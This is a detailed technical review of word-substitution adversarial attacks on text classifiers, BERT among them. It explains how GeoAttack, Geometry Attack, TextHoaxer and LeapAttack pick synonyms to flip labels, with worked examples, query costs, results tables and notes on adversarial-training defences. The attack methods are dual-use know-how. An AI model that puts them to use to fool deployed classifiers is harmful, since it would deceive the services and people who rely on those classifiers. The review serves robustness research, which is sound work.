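Meng and Wattenhofer also hired workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk to read 100 adversarial examples from each dataset along with their originals. Five workers judged each text. The majority answer became the text's label, and an AG News text without a majority counted as wrong.

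| Measure | IMDB, original | IMDB, altered | AG News, original | AG News, altered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Label correct | 92% | 90% | 90% | 81% |
| Similarity to the original (1 to 5) | 4.13 | 3.40 | 4.96 | 3.29 |
| Machine probably changed it (1 to 5) | 2.59 | 3.14 | 2.18 | 3.16 |

The fall on IMDB is two reviews in a hundred, which could easily be chance. These readers found that the altered reviews mostly kept their sentiment. The news items did worse on both label and similarity, and had a much larger share of their words replaced.

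The similarity scores are best compared with those for the unaltered originals. Workers who compared a film review with an identical copy rated the similarity only 4.13 out of 5, probably because long texts are tiring to compare. Relative to the originals, the altered reviews scored 0.73 points lower and the altered news items 1.67 points lower.

Meng and Wattenhofer conclude that people find the adversarial examples hard to recognise, but the last row of the table only weakly supports this. Suspicion rose by about half a point on IMDB and almost a full point on AG News, ending slightly above the middle of the scale in both cases. They also concede that some altered texts are ungrammatical.

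### Training the victim on its own mistakes

Adversarial training adds adversarial examples, with their correct labels, to a model's training data. Meng and Wattenhofer attacked the texts that their trained victim models classified correctly, added the successful adversarial examples to the training set, and trained the models further. They generated new examples in every epoch (pass through the data).

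Before this training, GeoAttack succeeded on 86% to 99% of texts, depending on the dataset and victim. By the last epoch, its success rate had fallen to between 10.22% and 30.23%. On IMDB, the attacks that still succeeded had to replace at least 8% of words on average, up from about 3%.

On IMDB, the retraining that made the two victims more robust also lowered their accuracy on unaltered reviews, from 88.49% to 74.58% for one and from 85.69% to 77.64% for the other, an average loss of 11 points. On AG News, accuracy stayed at about 91% to 92%. Meng and Wattenhofer point out that the loss on IMDB matches earlier findings with images, but they have no explanation for why AG News showed no such loss. They tested the retrained victims only against GeoAttack, so their results don't show whether the training protects against other attacks.

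### From GloVe to BERT

Meng and Wattenhofer limited GeoAttack to models with context-independent embeddings, in which a word has the same vector in every sentence, and named BERT as a future target. The projection does not need this restriction, since it requires only a vector for the whole text, which BERT provides.

Meng, Dong and colleagues (2021) carried out the extension in *Self-Supervised Contrastive Learning with Adversarial Perturbations for Defending Word Substitution-based Attacks* and named it Geometry Attack. They kept the projection but changed nearly everything else. The new attack calculates the gradient of the victim's loss (a measure of its error) with respect to each word's vector and picks the word with the largest gradient. This takes one backward pass through the model for the whole text, so the attack no longer blanks out the words one by one. To find replacements,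 it hides the chosen word, takes the words that BERT ranks as most probable in the gap, and discards those whose counter-fitted vectors have a cosine below 0.5 with the original. The replacements aren't always synonyms. In one news item, two underwriters who "pleaded guilty" became agents who "testified guilty".

Geometry Attack also drops DeepFool and the boundary point. It projects each displacement onto the gradient of the loss with respect to the text vector, the direction in which the victim's loss grows fastest. With two labels and a flat boundary, this is the same direction as b − v. With more labels and flat boundaries, it is a sum of the directions towards the wrong labels, weighted by their probabilities. The printed formula picks the projection with the largest absolute size, so it could select a long step in the opposite direction. This is probably a mistake, because Meng and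 colleagues describe the aim as raising the loss in every round.

Meng and colleagues compared four attacks on an ordinary fine-tuned BERT. DBpedia sorts Wikipedia entries into 14 topics. BAE-R is an attack that takes its replacement words from a language model. Each cell gives the success rate, then the share of words replaced.

| Dataset | Geometry Attack | TextFooler | PWWS | BAE-R |
|---|---|---|---|---|
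| AG News | 86.2%, 18.6% | 87.6%, 25.7% | 63.6%, 20.9% | 17.9%, 7.4% |
| Yelp | 94.6%, 10.6% | 94.3%, 10.4% | 97.0%, 7.1% | 42.1%, 6.7% |
| IMDB | 98.7%, 3.5% | 99.0%, 6.5% | 99.2%, 4.3% | 54.0%, 3.0% |
| DBpedia | 79.6%, 17.8% | 79.3%, 23.2% | 46.7%, 16.2% | 14.3%, 13.3% |

The success rates of Geometry Attack and TextFooler are within 1.5 points of each other on every dataset, although TextFooler uses only probabilities. With full access to the victim, Geometry Attack replaced fewer words than TextFooler on three of the four datasets but succeeded hardly any more often. PWWS is now slightly ahead on IMDB, where GeoAttack had beaten it by 7 and 15 points. The victim is different, and so is the PWWS code, which Meng and colleagues took from the public toolkit TextAttack. Still, the reversal is another reason to doubt that geometry produced the earlier lead.

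Geometry Attack's larger benefit was speed. It averaged 2.02 seconds per IMDB review, compared with 8.69 for TextFooler, 21.86 for PWWS and 24.10 for BAE-R. This was fast enough to generate new adversarial examples for every batch of training data. On AG News, training BERT on these examples cut Geometry Attack's success rate from 86.2% to 20.7%, while training on a set prepared in advance cut it only to 55.3%.

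The training also protected BERT against attacks it had not trained on. On AG News, TextFooler's success rate fell from 87.6% to 25.1%. The protection was weaker on IMDB, where the success rate fell to 51.4% for Geometry Attack but only to 75.3% for TextFooler and 79.1% for PWWS. BERT's accuracy on unaltered IMDB reviews fell only from 92.3% to 92.0%, whereas the older victim models had lost 11 points.

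Meng and colleagues also trained BERT, without labels, to give a text and its attacked version similar vectors, then fine-tuned it as usual on unaltered reviews. On IMDB, this reduced Geometry Attack's success rate from 98.7% to 84.2%. Adversarial training alone reduced it to 51.4%, and combining the two methods reduced it to 48.7%.

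## TextHoaxer: optimising a matrix of word-vector changes

Geometry Attack follows the gradient of the victim's loss, so it needs a private copy of the victim. TextHoaxer (Ye et al., AAAI 2022) also moves a text along a gradient, but it needs only the victim's predicted labels because its gradient comes from the similarity score, which the attacker can compute without the victim.

To save queries, TextHoaxer improves a single adversarial example from random initialisation instead of a group of candidates like HLBB's.

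### A text as a matrix of changes

Let E be the matrix whose rows are the counter-fitted vectors of the original words, and E′ the same matrix for the altered text. The perturbation matrix is

P = E′ − E.

For the eight-word review in which "ravishing" replaced "wonderful", P has eight rows of 300 numbers. The third row is the vector of "ravishing" minus the vector of "wonderful", and the other seven rows are all zeros. Restoring "wonderful" would make the third row all zeros too.

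An attacker can add, scale and slightly shift matrices, but not words. Ye and colleagues argue that a gradient can therefore guide a single candidate, so the attack doesn't need a group of them. They connect the idea to the "blessing of dimensionality", the observation that some problems become easier in spaces with many dimensions. The space for an average MR sentence has 6,000 dimensions, but very few of its points correspond to texts. If a word has 50 possible replacements, its row in the matrix can represent only those 50, so the attack must keep converting the matrix back into words.

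### The three terms of the loss

TextHoaxer looks for the matrix with the lowest loss among those whose texts have a wrong label. The loss is

L = λ₁ℓ_sim + λ₂ℓ_pwp + λ₃ℓ_spa,

with these terms:

- ℓ_sim = −Sim(x, x′), the similarity score with a minus sign, so that a lower loss means a more similar text;
- ℓ_pwp = Σ‖pᵢ‖², the squared length of each row of P, added up over all words;
- ℓ_spa = Σ|γᵢ|, where γᵢ is a magnitude that the attack assigns to each row.

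The weights are λ₁ = 1 for similarity and λ₂ = λ₃ = 0.1 for the other two terms, so similarity dominates. Ye and colleagues added the other terms because an update that follows similarity alone can change every row of P, including the rows of words that random initialisation left unchanged. Most words could then end up different, although the attack is meant to keep the text close to the original.

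The squared-length term compares words one pair at a time, whereas Sim compares whole texts. A replacement at distance 2 from the original word adds four times as much to the term as one at distance 1, so the term favours close synonyms.

The sparsity term is meant to keep the number of replaced words low. TextHoaxer writes each row as pᵢ = γᵢρᵢ, a magnitude times a direction, so a row with zero magnitude leaves the original word unchanged. It then penalises the absolute values of the magnitudes. This is a standard way to get exact zeros, because the penalty pulls small values towards zero as strongly as large ones, while a squared penalty pulls less as the value shrinks.

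However, Ye and colleagues start every magnitude γᵢ at 0.3 and calculate the direction as ρᵢ = pᵢ/γᵢ. This direction can have any length, so γᵢ is not the length of the row. A close synonym, a distant synonym and an unchanged word all begin with the same magnitude, so for a given text the sparsity term starts at the same value whether random initialisation replaced one word or ten.

### Rounding to the nearest synonym

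To turn P into a text, TextHoaxer adds each row to the vector of the corresponding original word and picks the nearest word in that word's synonym set.

Suppose the word vectors have two dimensions, the original word is at (0, 0), and its synonyms are at (1, 0) and (0, 2). An update changes the row from (0, 0) to (0.4, 0.1). The new point is 0.41 from the original word, 0.61 from the first synonym and 1.94 from the second. The nearest word is still the original, so the update doesn't change the text. Rows of (0.6, 0.1) and (3, 0.1) would both produce the synonym at (1, 0).

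As a result, the similarity score stays constant as the row changes within a region, then jumps at the region's edge. In this example, the original word stays in place as long as the first number is below 0.5 and the second is below 1, which are the halfway points to each synonym.

The same rule makes distant synonyms hard to reach with random noise. If the attacker starts at the original word and adds Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 0.5 to each coordinate, the result rounds to the synonym at (1, 0) about 16% of the time and to the one at (0, 2) about 2%. This fits Ye and colleagues' objection in *LeapAttack* that random directions may reach only some of the synonyms.

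TextHoaxer carries the unrounded matrix into the next iteration, so an update that leaves the text unchanged can still contribute to a later word change. For example, ignoring the penalties, two updates of (0.4, 0.1) add up to (0.8, 0.2), which rounds to the synonym at (1, 0).

### One iteration

An iteration starts with a matrix P and its adversarial text x′.

1. **Draw a direction.** TextHoaxer fills a matrix U, of the same shape as P, with random numbers from a Gaussian distribution with mean zero.
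2. **Form a neighbouring matrix.** This is V = P + βU, with β = 0.5.
3. **Turn it into words.** Starting from the original text, the attack replaces words in order of the length of their rows in V, longest first, each with the synonym nearest to eᵢ + vᵢ. Here eᵢ is the original word's vector. The attack stops as soon as the victim's label is wrong. The result is the neighbouring text v′.
4. **Compare similarity scores.** The estimated gradient for each row is gᵢ = −[Sim(x, v′) − Sim(x, x′)]/β · uᵢ.
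5. **Update the directions.** Each row becomes pᵢ − η₁(gᵢ + 2λ₂pᵢ), with η₁ = 0.3, and the attack recalculates ρᵢ = pᵢ/γᵢ.
6. **Update the magnitudes.** Each magnitude becomes γᵢ − η₂[λ₁∂ℓ_sim/∂γᵢ + θ(λ₃, γᵢ)], with η₂ = 0.05. The soft threshold θ moves a number towards zero by λ₃, and returns zero if the number was within λ₃ of zero already.

The attack uses the new directions and magnitudes to form a new P, which it turns into a new text. It repeats this for a set number of iterations and returns the adversarial text with the highest similarity.

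For example, suppose the altered text contains the synonym at (0, 2) and has a similarity of 0.60. The random draw for that row is (2, −2), so the neighbouring row is (0, 2) + 0.5 × (2, −2) = (1, 1), which rounds to the synonym at (1, 0). Suppose the label is still wrong with that synonym and the similarity is 0.70. Then

g = −(0.70 − 0.60)/0.5 × (2, −2) = (−0.4, 0.4),

and the updated row is

(0, 2) − 0.3 × [(−0.4, 0.4) + 0.2 × (0, 2)] = (0.12, 1.76).

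The updated row still rounds to the synonym at (0, 2). The attack has just tried a better word, but the update covers only 12% of the distance to the neighbouring row. With these settings, the fraction of the distance covered is always 1.2 times the gain in similarity, so even a large gain rarely moves the row far enough to change the word.

Ye and colleagues write that the attack keeps the best adversarial text it obtains after updating the matrix, but it's unclear whether the attack can also return v′ itself. If it can, it can benefit immediately from a lucky draw, and part of its success may come from random search. If it can't, it has to find the better word again through a series of small updates.

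### How good the estimate is

The formula for gᵢ has the same form as the one Cheng and colleagues used for images, but they set β to 0.005 and averaged 20 random directions for each move, while TextHoaxer uses one. In 6,000 dimensions, a single random direction is typically almost at right angles to the true gradient (if there is one), with a cosine of about 0.01.

TextHoaxer needs noise large enough to change words. With a much smaller β, the neighbouring matrix would usually round to the same text, so the difference in similarity would be zero and the estimate would be useless.

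Large noise also causes a problem in step 3, where the length of each row decides which words the attack replaces first. If the noise has a variance of 1, as is usual, then βuᵢ has a length of about 8.7 in 300 dimensions. If the word vectors have length 1, two of them can be at most 2 apart. The order of replacement would then depend mostly on the noise and hardly at all on P, so v′ would resemble a second random initialisation. This is only a rough estimate, because Ye and colleagues specify neither the variance nor the length of the vectors.

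Computing similarity scores takes no queries, so an iteration uses queries only to check labels as the attack replaces words. If the neighbouring text and the updated text each need three replacements to get a wrong label, the iteration takes about six queries, and a limit of 1,000 queries allows roughly 160 iterations. A single mutation in HLBB can take about 50 queries. But if a neighbouring matrix fails to change the label of an average IMDB review, TextHoaxer could use about 200 queries to establish this, and the paper gives no rule for what to do next.

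### Whose slope it is

TextHoaxer uses the gradient of the similarity score, and both scores in the formula come from the attacker's own similarity model. The image attack of Cheng and colleagues instead followed a gradient that depended on the victim. *LBA* (2026), a recent attack that uses TextHoaxer as a baseline, describes TextHoaxer as gradient-based, which here refers to the gradient of the similarity score rather than the victim's gradient.

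The victim's labels determine which texts count, and they also affect the slope indirectly because the attack stops replacing words once the label changes. Suppose one random direction changes the label after two replacements and another after five. The text with two replacements will probably be more similar to the original, so P will move towards the direction that crossed the boundary sooner. The update therefore reflects some information about the boundary, but TextHoaxer never estimates the boundary's position or orientation.

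This weakens Ye and colleagues' argument that the gradient saves the attack from having to try every synonym. An attacker can find the synonym that gives the highest similarity by scoring all of them, without querying the classifier. Queries are needed only to find out which of the resulting texts the classifier mislabels, and the gradient of the similarity score is not designed to predict that.

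### The printed rule for magnitudes

Step 6 looks like a mistake in the paper. Normally, an optimiser first takes a gradient step on the similarity term and then applies the soft threshold to the result:

γᵢ ← θ(η₂λ₃, γᵢ − η₂λ₁∂ℓ_sim/∂γᵢ).

This lowers every positive magnitude by a fixed 0.005 per iteration and sets the smallest ones to exactly zero. The printed rule instead adds the threshold function to the gradient. The function is zero for magnitudes between −0.1 and 0.1, so the sparsity term has no effect on the values it should eliminate. Its effect on larger magnitudes weakens as they approach 0.1. Without the similarity term, a magnitude that starts at 0.3 falls to 0.29, then to 0.2805, and continues towards 0.1 without reaching zero.

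In practice the difference may be small, because rounding produces the zeros anyway. A row that starts at a synonym and shrinks to less than half its length rounds back to the original word, unless a closer synonym lies on the way. Without the other terms, the printed rule shrinks the row that far in 28 iterations and the standard rule in about 30. The squared-length term needs only 12, because it shortens every row by 6% in each iteration. It takes equally long for close and distant synonyms, since the shortening is proportional to the row's length.

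So even if Ye and colleagues ran the rule exactly as printed, they probably got much the same texts as the standard rule would have given. Their released code would show which rule produced their results.

The magnitude update has two other oddities. The printed gradient omits the contribution of the squared-length term, which also depends on γᵢ. The attack also estimates the slope of the similarity term by removing the word at position i from the adversarial text, although a magnitude of zero restores the original word rather than leaving the position empty. Restoring the word, as HLBB does, would have measured the relevant change more directly, and computing its similarity score would have required no queries.

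### Results with 1,000 queries

Ye and colleagues compared TextHoaxer with HLBB and four soft-label attacks on eight datasets, with 1,000 queries per text. The eighth dataset, mMNLI, is a version of MNLI with sentences from genres absent from the training data. The attacks used the same random initialisation, so their success rates were the same. Each cell gives the similarity score, then the perturbation rate, for attacks on BERT.

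| Dataset | TextHoaxer | HLBB |
|---|---|---|
| MR | 67.3%, 11.9% | 62.5%, 14.5% |
| AG News | 63.2%, 15.8% | 60.5%, 17.8% |
| Yahoo | 70.2%, 6.8% | 68.7%, 7.5% |
| Yelp | 73.8%, 9.6% | 71.9%, 10.4% |
| IMDB | 84.7%, 5.2% | 83.2%, 5.6% |
| SNLI | 38.7%, 16.6% | 35.9%, 18.5% |
| MNLI | 52.9%, 12.7% | 49.6%, 14.5% |
| mMNLI | 54.4%, 12.5% | 50.7%, 14.3% |

TextHoaxer leads in every row. It also beat all five other attacks on both measures against WordCNN and WordLSTM, which Ye and colleagues tested on the first five datasets. They don't report how much the results vary between runs, which would be useful because the method is random, but a lead in all 18 tests is unlikely to be luck.

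TextHoaxer's lead is modest. On MR, it replaced about 2.4 words per sentence, compared with about 2.9 for HLBB. On the four datasets with longer texts, it replaced between 0.8 and 1.3 fewer words per text. Its narrowest leads in similarity were 0.4 points, over soft-label attacks that used only labels.

TextHoaxer's lead also seems to depend on the tight query budget. In its own paper, which sets no query limit, HLBB matched TextHoaxer's similarity on MR, exceeded it on IMDB, and changed fewer words on both. The comparison is rough because those tests capped the number of changed words, but it suggests HLBB's search works well enough when it has enough queries to finish. Ye and colleagues also tested smaller budgets of 100, 400 and 700 queries on IMDB reviews with WordLSTM, and TextHoaxer was ahead at each. They report no results above 1,000 queries.

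Yu and colleagues provide some independent evidence that TextHoaxer outperforms HLBB. When they attacked BERT on SNLI and both versions of MNLI, with 500 queries per text and their stricter rules for success, TextHoaxer succeeded on 61.0%, 64.0% and 63.8% of the texts. Their own attack, TextHacker, beat TextHoaxer by 4.3 to 9.3 points and HLBB by 10.0 to 13.1 points, so TextHoaxer was ahead of HLBB on all three datasets.

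The cause of the improvement is less clear. Ye and colleagues credit the gradient and the use of a single candidate, but they didn't test the attack without either one, or without any of the terms in the loss. Stopping as soon as the label changes may matter just as much, because it prevents unnecessary replacements. In the HLBB tests, undoing unnecessary replacements accounted for most of the fall in the perturbation rate. The most informative test would replace the estimated gradient with a random direction and leave the rest of TextHoaxer unchanged.

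### A tie among human readers

TextHoaxer searches for texts with a high similarity score and is then evaluated with the same kind of score, so human readers are a more independent check. Ye and colleagues picked 20 original texts, five each from MR, AG News, Yelp and IMDB, and asked people to rank six altered versions of each by how close they were in meaning to the original. Readers could give ties, and a lower rank meant a closer meaning.

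The table also shows the automatic similarity scores on MR against BERT. TextBugger and DeepWordBug are soft-label attacks that rank words by their effect on the victim's probabilities.

| Attack | Mean human rank | Standard deviation | Similarity on MR |
|---|---|---|---|
| TextHoaxer | 3.39 | 1.44 | 67.3% |
| HLBB | 3.39 | 1.51 | 62.5% |
| TextFooler | 3.43 | 1.79 | 56.7% |
| DeepWordBug | 3.52 | 1.72 | 61.5% |
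| PWWS | 3.58 | 1.55 | 59.3% |
| TextBugger | 3.67 | 1.55 | 61.7% |

TextHoaxer and HLBB tied for the best average rank. All six attacks averaged within 0.17 of 3.5, which is what ranking the texts at random would give. TextFooler came third, 0.04 behind the leaders, although it had the lowest automatically measured similarity in 10 of the 12 tests on these four datasets.

The study was probably too small to detect a real difference, though the paper doesn't give the number of readers. One reader would supply 20 rankings, giving each average a standard error of about 0.33, which is larger than the gap between first and last place. Ten readers would reduce that to about 0.11 if their rankings were independent, but the differences among the top few attacks would still be too small to distinguish from chance.

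The tie therefore leaves only the automatic scores to support the claim that TextHoaxer's texts are better than HLBB's, though it doesn't prove that they are no better. The ranking only compares the altered texts with one another, so it can't establish Ye and colleagues' conclusion that their adversarial examples retain important information from the originals. Even the best of the six could have lost the meaning.

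Some of their published examples, all from attacks on WordLSTM, show why this matters. In a Yelp review, "very nice staff" became "rather nice staff" and "great" became "noteworthy", which weakens the praise but keeps it recognisable. In a film review, "intense" became "ponderous", which many readers would take as a criticism. In a Yahoo question about writing 13 as a fraction, the attack replaced "fraction" with "percentage", which changes the answer.

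## LeapAttack: estimating a direction from sampled synonyms

A few months after TextHoaxer, much the same team published LeapAttack. Ye and colleagues start by objecting that TextHoaxer reaches only some of the permitted words, because it draws a random direction first and then looks for the nearest synonym.

LeapAttack reverses the order by first submitting the text with randomly chosen real synonyms, then estimating a direction from the resulting labels. If a word has 50 permitted replacements and the attack tries five per iteration, each synonym has a one-in-ten chance of being tried each time, however far it is from the current word. Over 100 iterations, the attack has about a 1 in 38,000 chance of never trying a particular synonym.

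The two attacks also follow different slopes. TextHoaxer estimates how the similarity score changes, while LeapAttack estimates the gradient of

Q = f_y′ − f_y,

where f_y is the victim's score for the correct label and f_y′ its score for the wrong one. The attacker can't see either score, but the label shows whether Q is positive. The gradient of Q leads further into the wrong class, and similarity plays no part in it. *LimeAttack* (2023) is therefore inaccurate in describing both attacks as optimising similarity and perturbation rate. LeapAttack uses similarity only to decide which words to restore first and which text to return at the end.

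### One iteration

LeapAttack begins with the same random initialisation as HLBB and TextHoaxer. It then runs 100 iterations of four steps:

1. **Restore original words.** The attack uses HLBB's procedure, which tests each original word on its own and then restores words in order of similarity until just before the label would revert. HLBB runs it once, before its genetic stage, while LeapAttack runs it in every iteration.
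2. **Try synonyms.** For each word that is still changed, the attack picks k = 5 synonyms at random. It submits the text with each one in turn, leaving all the other words alone, and records μ = +1 if the label is still wrong and μ = −1 if it is correct.
3. **Estimate a direction.** Let d_l be the vector of the l-th sampled synonym minus the vector of the current word, and let μ̄ be the average of the five answers. The estimate for this position is g = 1/(k − 1) · Σ(μ_l − μ̄)d_l.
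4. **Choose new words.** At each changed position, the attack selects the synonym whose difference vector from the current word has the highest cosine with g. It then goes back to the original text, puts in the new words one at a time, and stops as soon as the label is wrong.

Step 1 replaces the binary search used in HopSkipJumpAttack, the image attack from which LeapAttack borrows its estimator. A binary search can get as close to the boundary as the attacker likes, but restoring words leaves the text one word away, which can still be far. In one of GeoAttack's film reviews, "smashing" alone covered nearly the whole distance.

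One pass of restoring words can also stop too early. The attack stops when restoring the next word on its list would bring back the correct label, even though it might have been able to restore some of the words further down. LeapAttack makes a new list in the next iteration, so it has another chance to restore them.

As in the image attack, the benefit of moving further into the wrong class comes in the next iteration. Suppose a text has two changed words, and restoring either one would bring back the correct label. If LeapAttack finds a synonym for one of them that keeps the label wrong on its own, it can restore the other in the next iteration. The new synonym may be a slightly worse match, but the text now has one changed word instead of two.

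However, LeapAttack can only shrink the set of changed positions. It sets the estimate to zero for every unchanged word, and a word with a zero estimate stays as it is, so the attack never changes a word again after restoring it. If the best adversarial text changes a word that random initialisation left unchanged, LeapAttack can't find that text. TextHoaxer can in principle, because it adds noise to every row of its matrix. *LimeAttack* also criticises random initialisation for limiting the quality of the final text, and starts from the original text instead.

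### A worked estimate

Suppose the word vectors have two dimensions, and the attack has tried five synonyms at one position. The first three left the label wrong, and the other two restored the correct one.

| Synonym | Difference vector | μ | Weight (μ − μ̄) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | (2, 0) | +1 | 0.8 |
| B | (1, 3) | +1 | 0.8 |
| C | (3, 3) | +1 | 0.8 |
| D | (−2, 1) | −1 | −1.2 |
| E | (0, −1) | −1 | −1.2 |

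The average answer is (3 − 2)/5 = 0.2, which gives the weights 0.8 and −1.2. The difference vectors of A, B and C add up to (6, 6), and those of D and E to (−2, 0), so

g = ¼ [0.8 × (6, 6) − 1.2 × (−2, 0)] = (1.8, 1.2).

The weights add up to zero, so the current word's vector cancels out, leaving a multiple of the difference between the average successful synonym and the average failed one. Here the successful synonyms average (2, 2) and the failed ones (−1, 0), and 0.6 times the difference is again (1.8, 1.2). The estimated direction therefore points from the average failed synonym toward the average successful one. *PAT* (Ye, Chen and colleagues, 2023) later built an attack around adversarial and non-adversarial prototypes.

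Among the tested synonyms, C has the highest cosine with g, at 0.98. Suppose the synonym set also contains a word F at (4, 2), which the attack hasn't tried. Its cosine is 0.99, so LeapAttack chooses F. The attack can therefore choose any of the 50 synonyms using an estimate from only five.

A word at (2, 1) would have the same cosine as F, although it is only half as far from the current word. Ye and colleagues consider it an advantage that the cosine compares only directions, because no synonym lies exactly where the estimate points. Ignoring length also means that the rule ranks a small change no higher than a large one in the same direction.

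The rule also almost always replaces the current word when g isn't zero, because that word's difference vector is all zeros and has no direction to compare with g by cosine. A typical TextHoaxer update, by contrast, is too small to change any word.

### When all five answers agree

If all five synonyms leave the label wrong, every answer is +1 and so is the average, which makes all five weights 0. Then g is the zero vector and the word stays as it is. The same happens if all five restore the correct label. In either case, the attack has used five queries without finding a direction.

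When all five answers are +1, the subtraction gives a zero vector, which is appropriate because identical answers don't show which synonyms work better. Without the subtraction, the estimate would be the average of the five difference vectors, which points towards the middle of whichever synonyms the attack happened to draw.

How often this happens depends on how close the text is to the boundary. If a share q of the synonyms at a position leaves the label wrong, the chance that five random draws agree is about q⁵ + (1 − q)⁵:

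- With q = 50%, the chance is 6%.
- With q = 80%, it is 33%.
- With q = 90%, it is 59%.
- With q = 95%, it is 77%.

Right after random initialisation, an IMDB review has more than 60 replaced words, and changing one of them rarely affects the label. Most values of q are therefore close to 100%, so most estimates are zero. Restoring original words until the label is about to revert makes each remaining replacement matter more, which lowers q and gives the attack a mixture of labels.

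Chen and colleagues proved for images that their estimate is valid only near the boundary, and Ye and colleagues cite the same reason for restoring words first. In text there is also a more basic reason, which is that far from the boundary all five probes usually return the same answer and so give no estimate. Five probes usually agree at q = 90%, but the 100 probes that the image attack uses in its first round would almost never all agree at that rate.

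Five answers of +1 mean that the attacker could use any of the five words and still fool the victim. LeapAttack doesn't use this information, but the attacker could score all five words for similarity without further queries and keep the best one.

### What an iteration costs

Ye and colleagues don't report the number of queries per iteration, but it follows from the steps. Suppose an iteration starts with eight changed words, and the attack can restore three of them:

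- Testing each original word on its own takes 8 queries.
- Restoring takes 3 more. The attack already knows that the label stays wrong after the first word, so it needs queries only for the second, the third, and the fourth, which fails.
- Trying five synonyms for each of the five remaining words takes 25.
- Putting in the new words takes between 1 and 5, depending on when the label changes.

The total is at most 41. In a later iteration where the attack can't restore any of eight changed words, it needs 8 queries for the tests, 40 for the synonyms and up to 8 for the new words, or at most 56. LeapAttack can update all eight positions with roughly the same number of queries that HLBB can use on one mutation (about 50), which improves one position in one candidate.

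These counts suggest that LeapAttack doesn't need all of its 100 iterations. On Yelp, for example, it ends with about nine changed words per review, so an iteration takes around 60 queries. Ye and colleagues found that it stopped improving after 2,908 queries, which would be fewer than 50 iterations at that rate.

### Results against BERT

This time Ye and colleagues dropped the 1,000-query budget and let the attacks run until they stopped improving. The first three results columns give the similarity score and then the perturbation rate, and the last two give the number of queries until the attack converged.

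| Dataset | LeapAttack | HLBB | TextHoaxer | Queries, LeapAttack | Queries, HLBB |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MR | 68.0%, 10.4% | 64.8%, 13.4% | 67.3%, 11.8% | 750 | 1,905 |
| AG News | 69.9%, 10.9% | 68.9%, 12.8% | 63.8%, 15.7% | 2,572 | 7,137 |
| Yahoo | 72.0%, 4.9% | 71.6%, 5.9% | 70.9%, 6.7% | 1,812 | 6,263 |
| Yelp | 80.5%, 6.0% | 78.4%, 7.1% | 74.6%, 9.3% | 2,908 | 10,431 |
| IMDB | 89.3%, 2.9% | 87.5%, 3.3% | 85.3%, 4.9% | 2,795 | 10,004 |

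LeapAttack has the best scores in every row, and it also leads on both measures against WordCNN and WordLSTM. Its lead over HLBB in similarity is between 0.4 and 3.2 points. The difference in queries is much larger, with HLBB needing 2.5 to 3.6 times as many.

The table also shows how TextHoaxer and HLBB compare when both can run to the end, which the *TextHoaxer* paper left open. With 1,000 queries per text, TextHoaxer beat HLBB on every dataset. Without that limit, HLBB is ahead on four of the five, all except MR. TextHoaxer is therefore the better choice when queries are limited, but it converges early to a worse text.

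LeapAttack's lead over HLBB is less certain than it looks in the table. Maheshwary and colleagues reported similarities for HLBB within about a point of LeapAttack's on MR, Yelp and IMDB. They limited the number of changed words, which probably raised their averages, so the two sets of results aren't directly comparable. Still, differences in test rules can easily produce a gap of a point or two between these attacks.

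To compare LeapAttack with TextHoaxer at the same number of queries, Ye and colleagues stopped LeapAttack when TextHoaxer had converged. On AG News, LeapAttack had a similarity of 68.8% after 1,400 queries, compared with 63.8% for TextHoaxer. It also had higher similarity on Yelp (77.1% against 74.6%) and IMDB (86.7% against 85.3%) after about 1,400 queries. On MR, LeapAttack had already finished when TextHoaxer converged. On Yahoo, TextHoaxer had slightly higher similarity after 1,500 queries (70.9% against 70.4%). LeapAttack had the lower perturbation rate on all five datasets.

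On IMDB, LeapAttack led TextHoaxer by 1.4 points when TextHoaxer stopped improving and by 4.0 points at the end. Most of its advantage comes from continuing to find better texts after TextHoaxer stops. This is a strength, but it is of little use to an attacker who can make relatively few queries. Ye and colleagues argue that their attack suits commercial services with query limits, but at 2,908 queries per text, Microsoft's free monthly allowance would cover only one Yelp review.

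The paper has no test with human readers, and some of its published examples are weak. In a Yelp review of a buffet, LeapAttack replaced "delicious" with "loverly" in "The prime rib was delicious", which changed the label from positive to negative. A reader would probably take "loverly" for a typing error or a joke. In a sports story from AG News, "makes Waltham's day" became "makes Waltham's jours", and the label changed from sports to world. The French word may be in the synonym set because the word vectors place it near "day", but an English news writer wouldn't use it.

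### Short texts favour TextHoaxer

On the three inference datasets, LeapAttack changed the fewest words, but TextHoaxer kept the highest similarity. Each cell again gives the similarity score and then the perturbation rate for attacks on BERT.

| Dataset | LeapAttack | HLBB | TextHoaxer |
|---|---|---|---|
| SNLI | 36.2%, 15.9% | 36.6%, 18.2% | 38.9%, 16.4% |
| MNLI | 51.5%, 11.9% | 50.3%, 14.2% | 53.2%, 12.6% |
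| mMNLI | 53.2%, 11.3% | 51.8%, 13.8% | 54.7%, 12.4% |

On SNLI, even HLBB has slightly higher similarity than LeapAttack. Ye and colleagues describe LeapAttack's similarity on these datasets as comparatively high and don't discuss why other attacks score higher.

The likely reason is that the texts are short. At eight words per text, a perturbation rate of 15.9% means an average of 1.3 changed words. LeapAttack gains similarity by finding a strong synonym for one word so that it can restore another. If only one word has changed, there is no other word to restore, and a synonym that moves the text deeper into the wrong class brings no benefit. The attack then needs the word closest in meaning that still fools the victim. TextHoaxer uses the similarity score to guide its updates, and HLBB uses it to choose between synonyms, but LeapAttack chooses synonyms without it.

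The fixed positions may also limit LeapAttack more in short texts, where the first round of restoring original words may leave only one word changed. The attack can then never try a different position.

LeapAttack scores slightly lower than HLBB on SNLI, which suggests that it uses its trial texts only to estimate the direction and then discards them. The difference is only 0.4 points, so it could also be chance. But with one changed word and five random synonyms per iteration, LeapAttack should soon have tried nearly every word in the synonym set. If it kept the most similar one that left the label wrong, it should do at least as well as HLBB, which searches the same set. Keeping these texts would require no extra queries.

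### Victims with adversarial training

Ye and colleagues also tested LeapAttack on WordCNN and WordLSTM models trained on adversarial examples from HotFlip, a white-box attack. On AG News and IMDB, it reduced these models' accuracy from between 87.2% and 94.3% to between 6.1% and 10.3%. Because random initialisation determines the success rate, these results mainly show that HotFlip training offers little protection against an attacker who may replace any number of words with random synonyms.

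LeapAttack produced the best texts here too. Its similarity was 2.6 to 3.5 points higher than TextHoaxer's in all four tests, and it changed fewer words.

These results are hard to interpret because LeapAttack did better against the defended WordLSTM on AG News than against the ordinary one. It changed 7.1% of the words instead of 11.2%, and similarity was 77.3% instead of 71.8%. Adversarial training should make a model harder to attack. Ye and colleagues took the training code from another research project, so the defended victims probably differ from the ordinary ones in other ways. Their accuracy before the attack also differed, at 94.3% and 90.2%.

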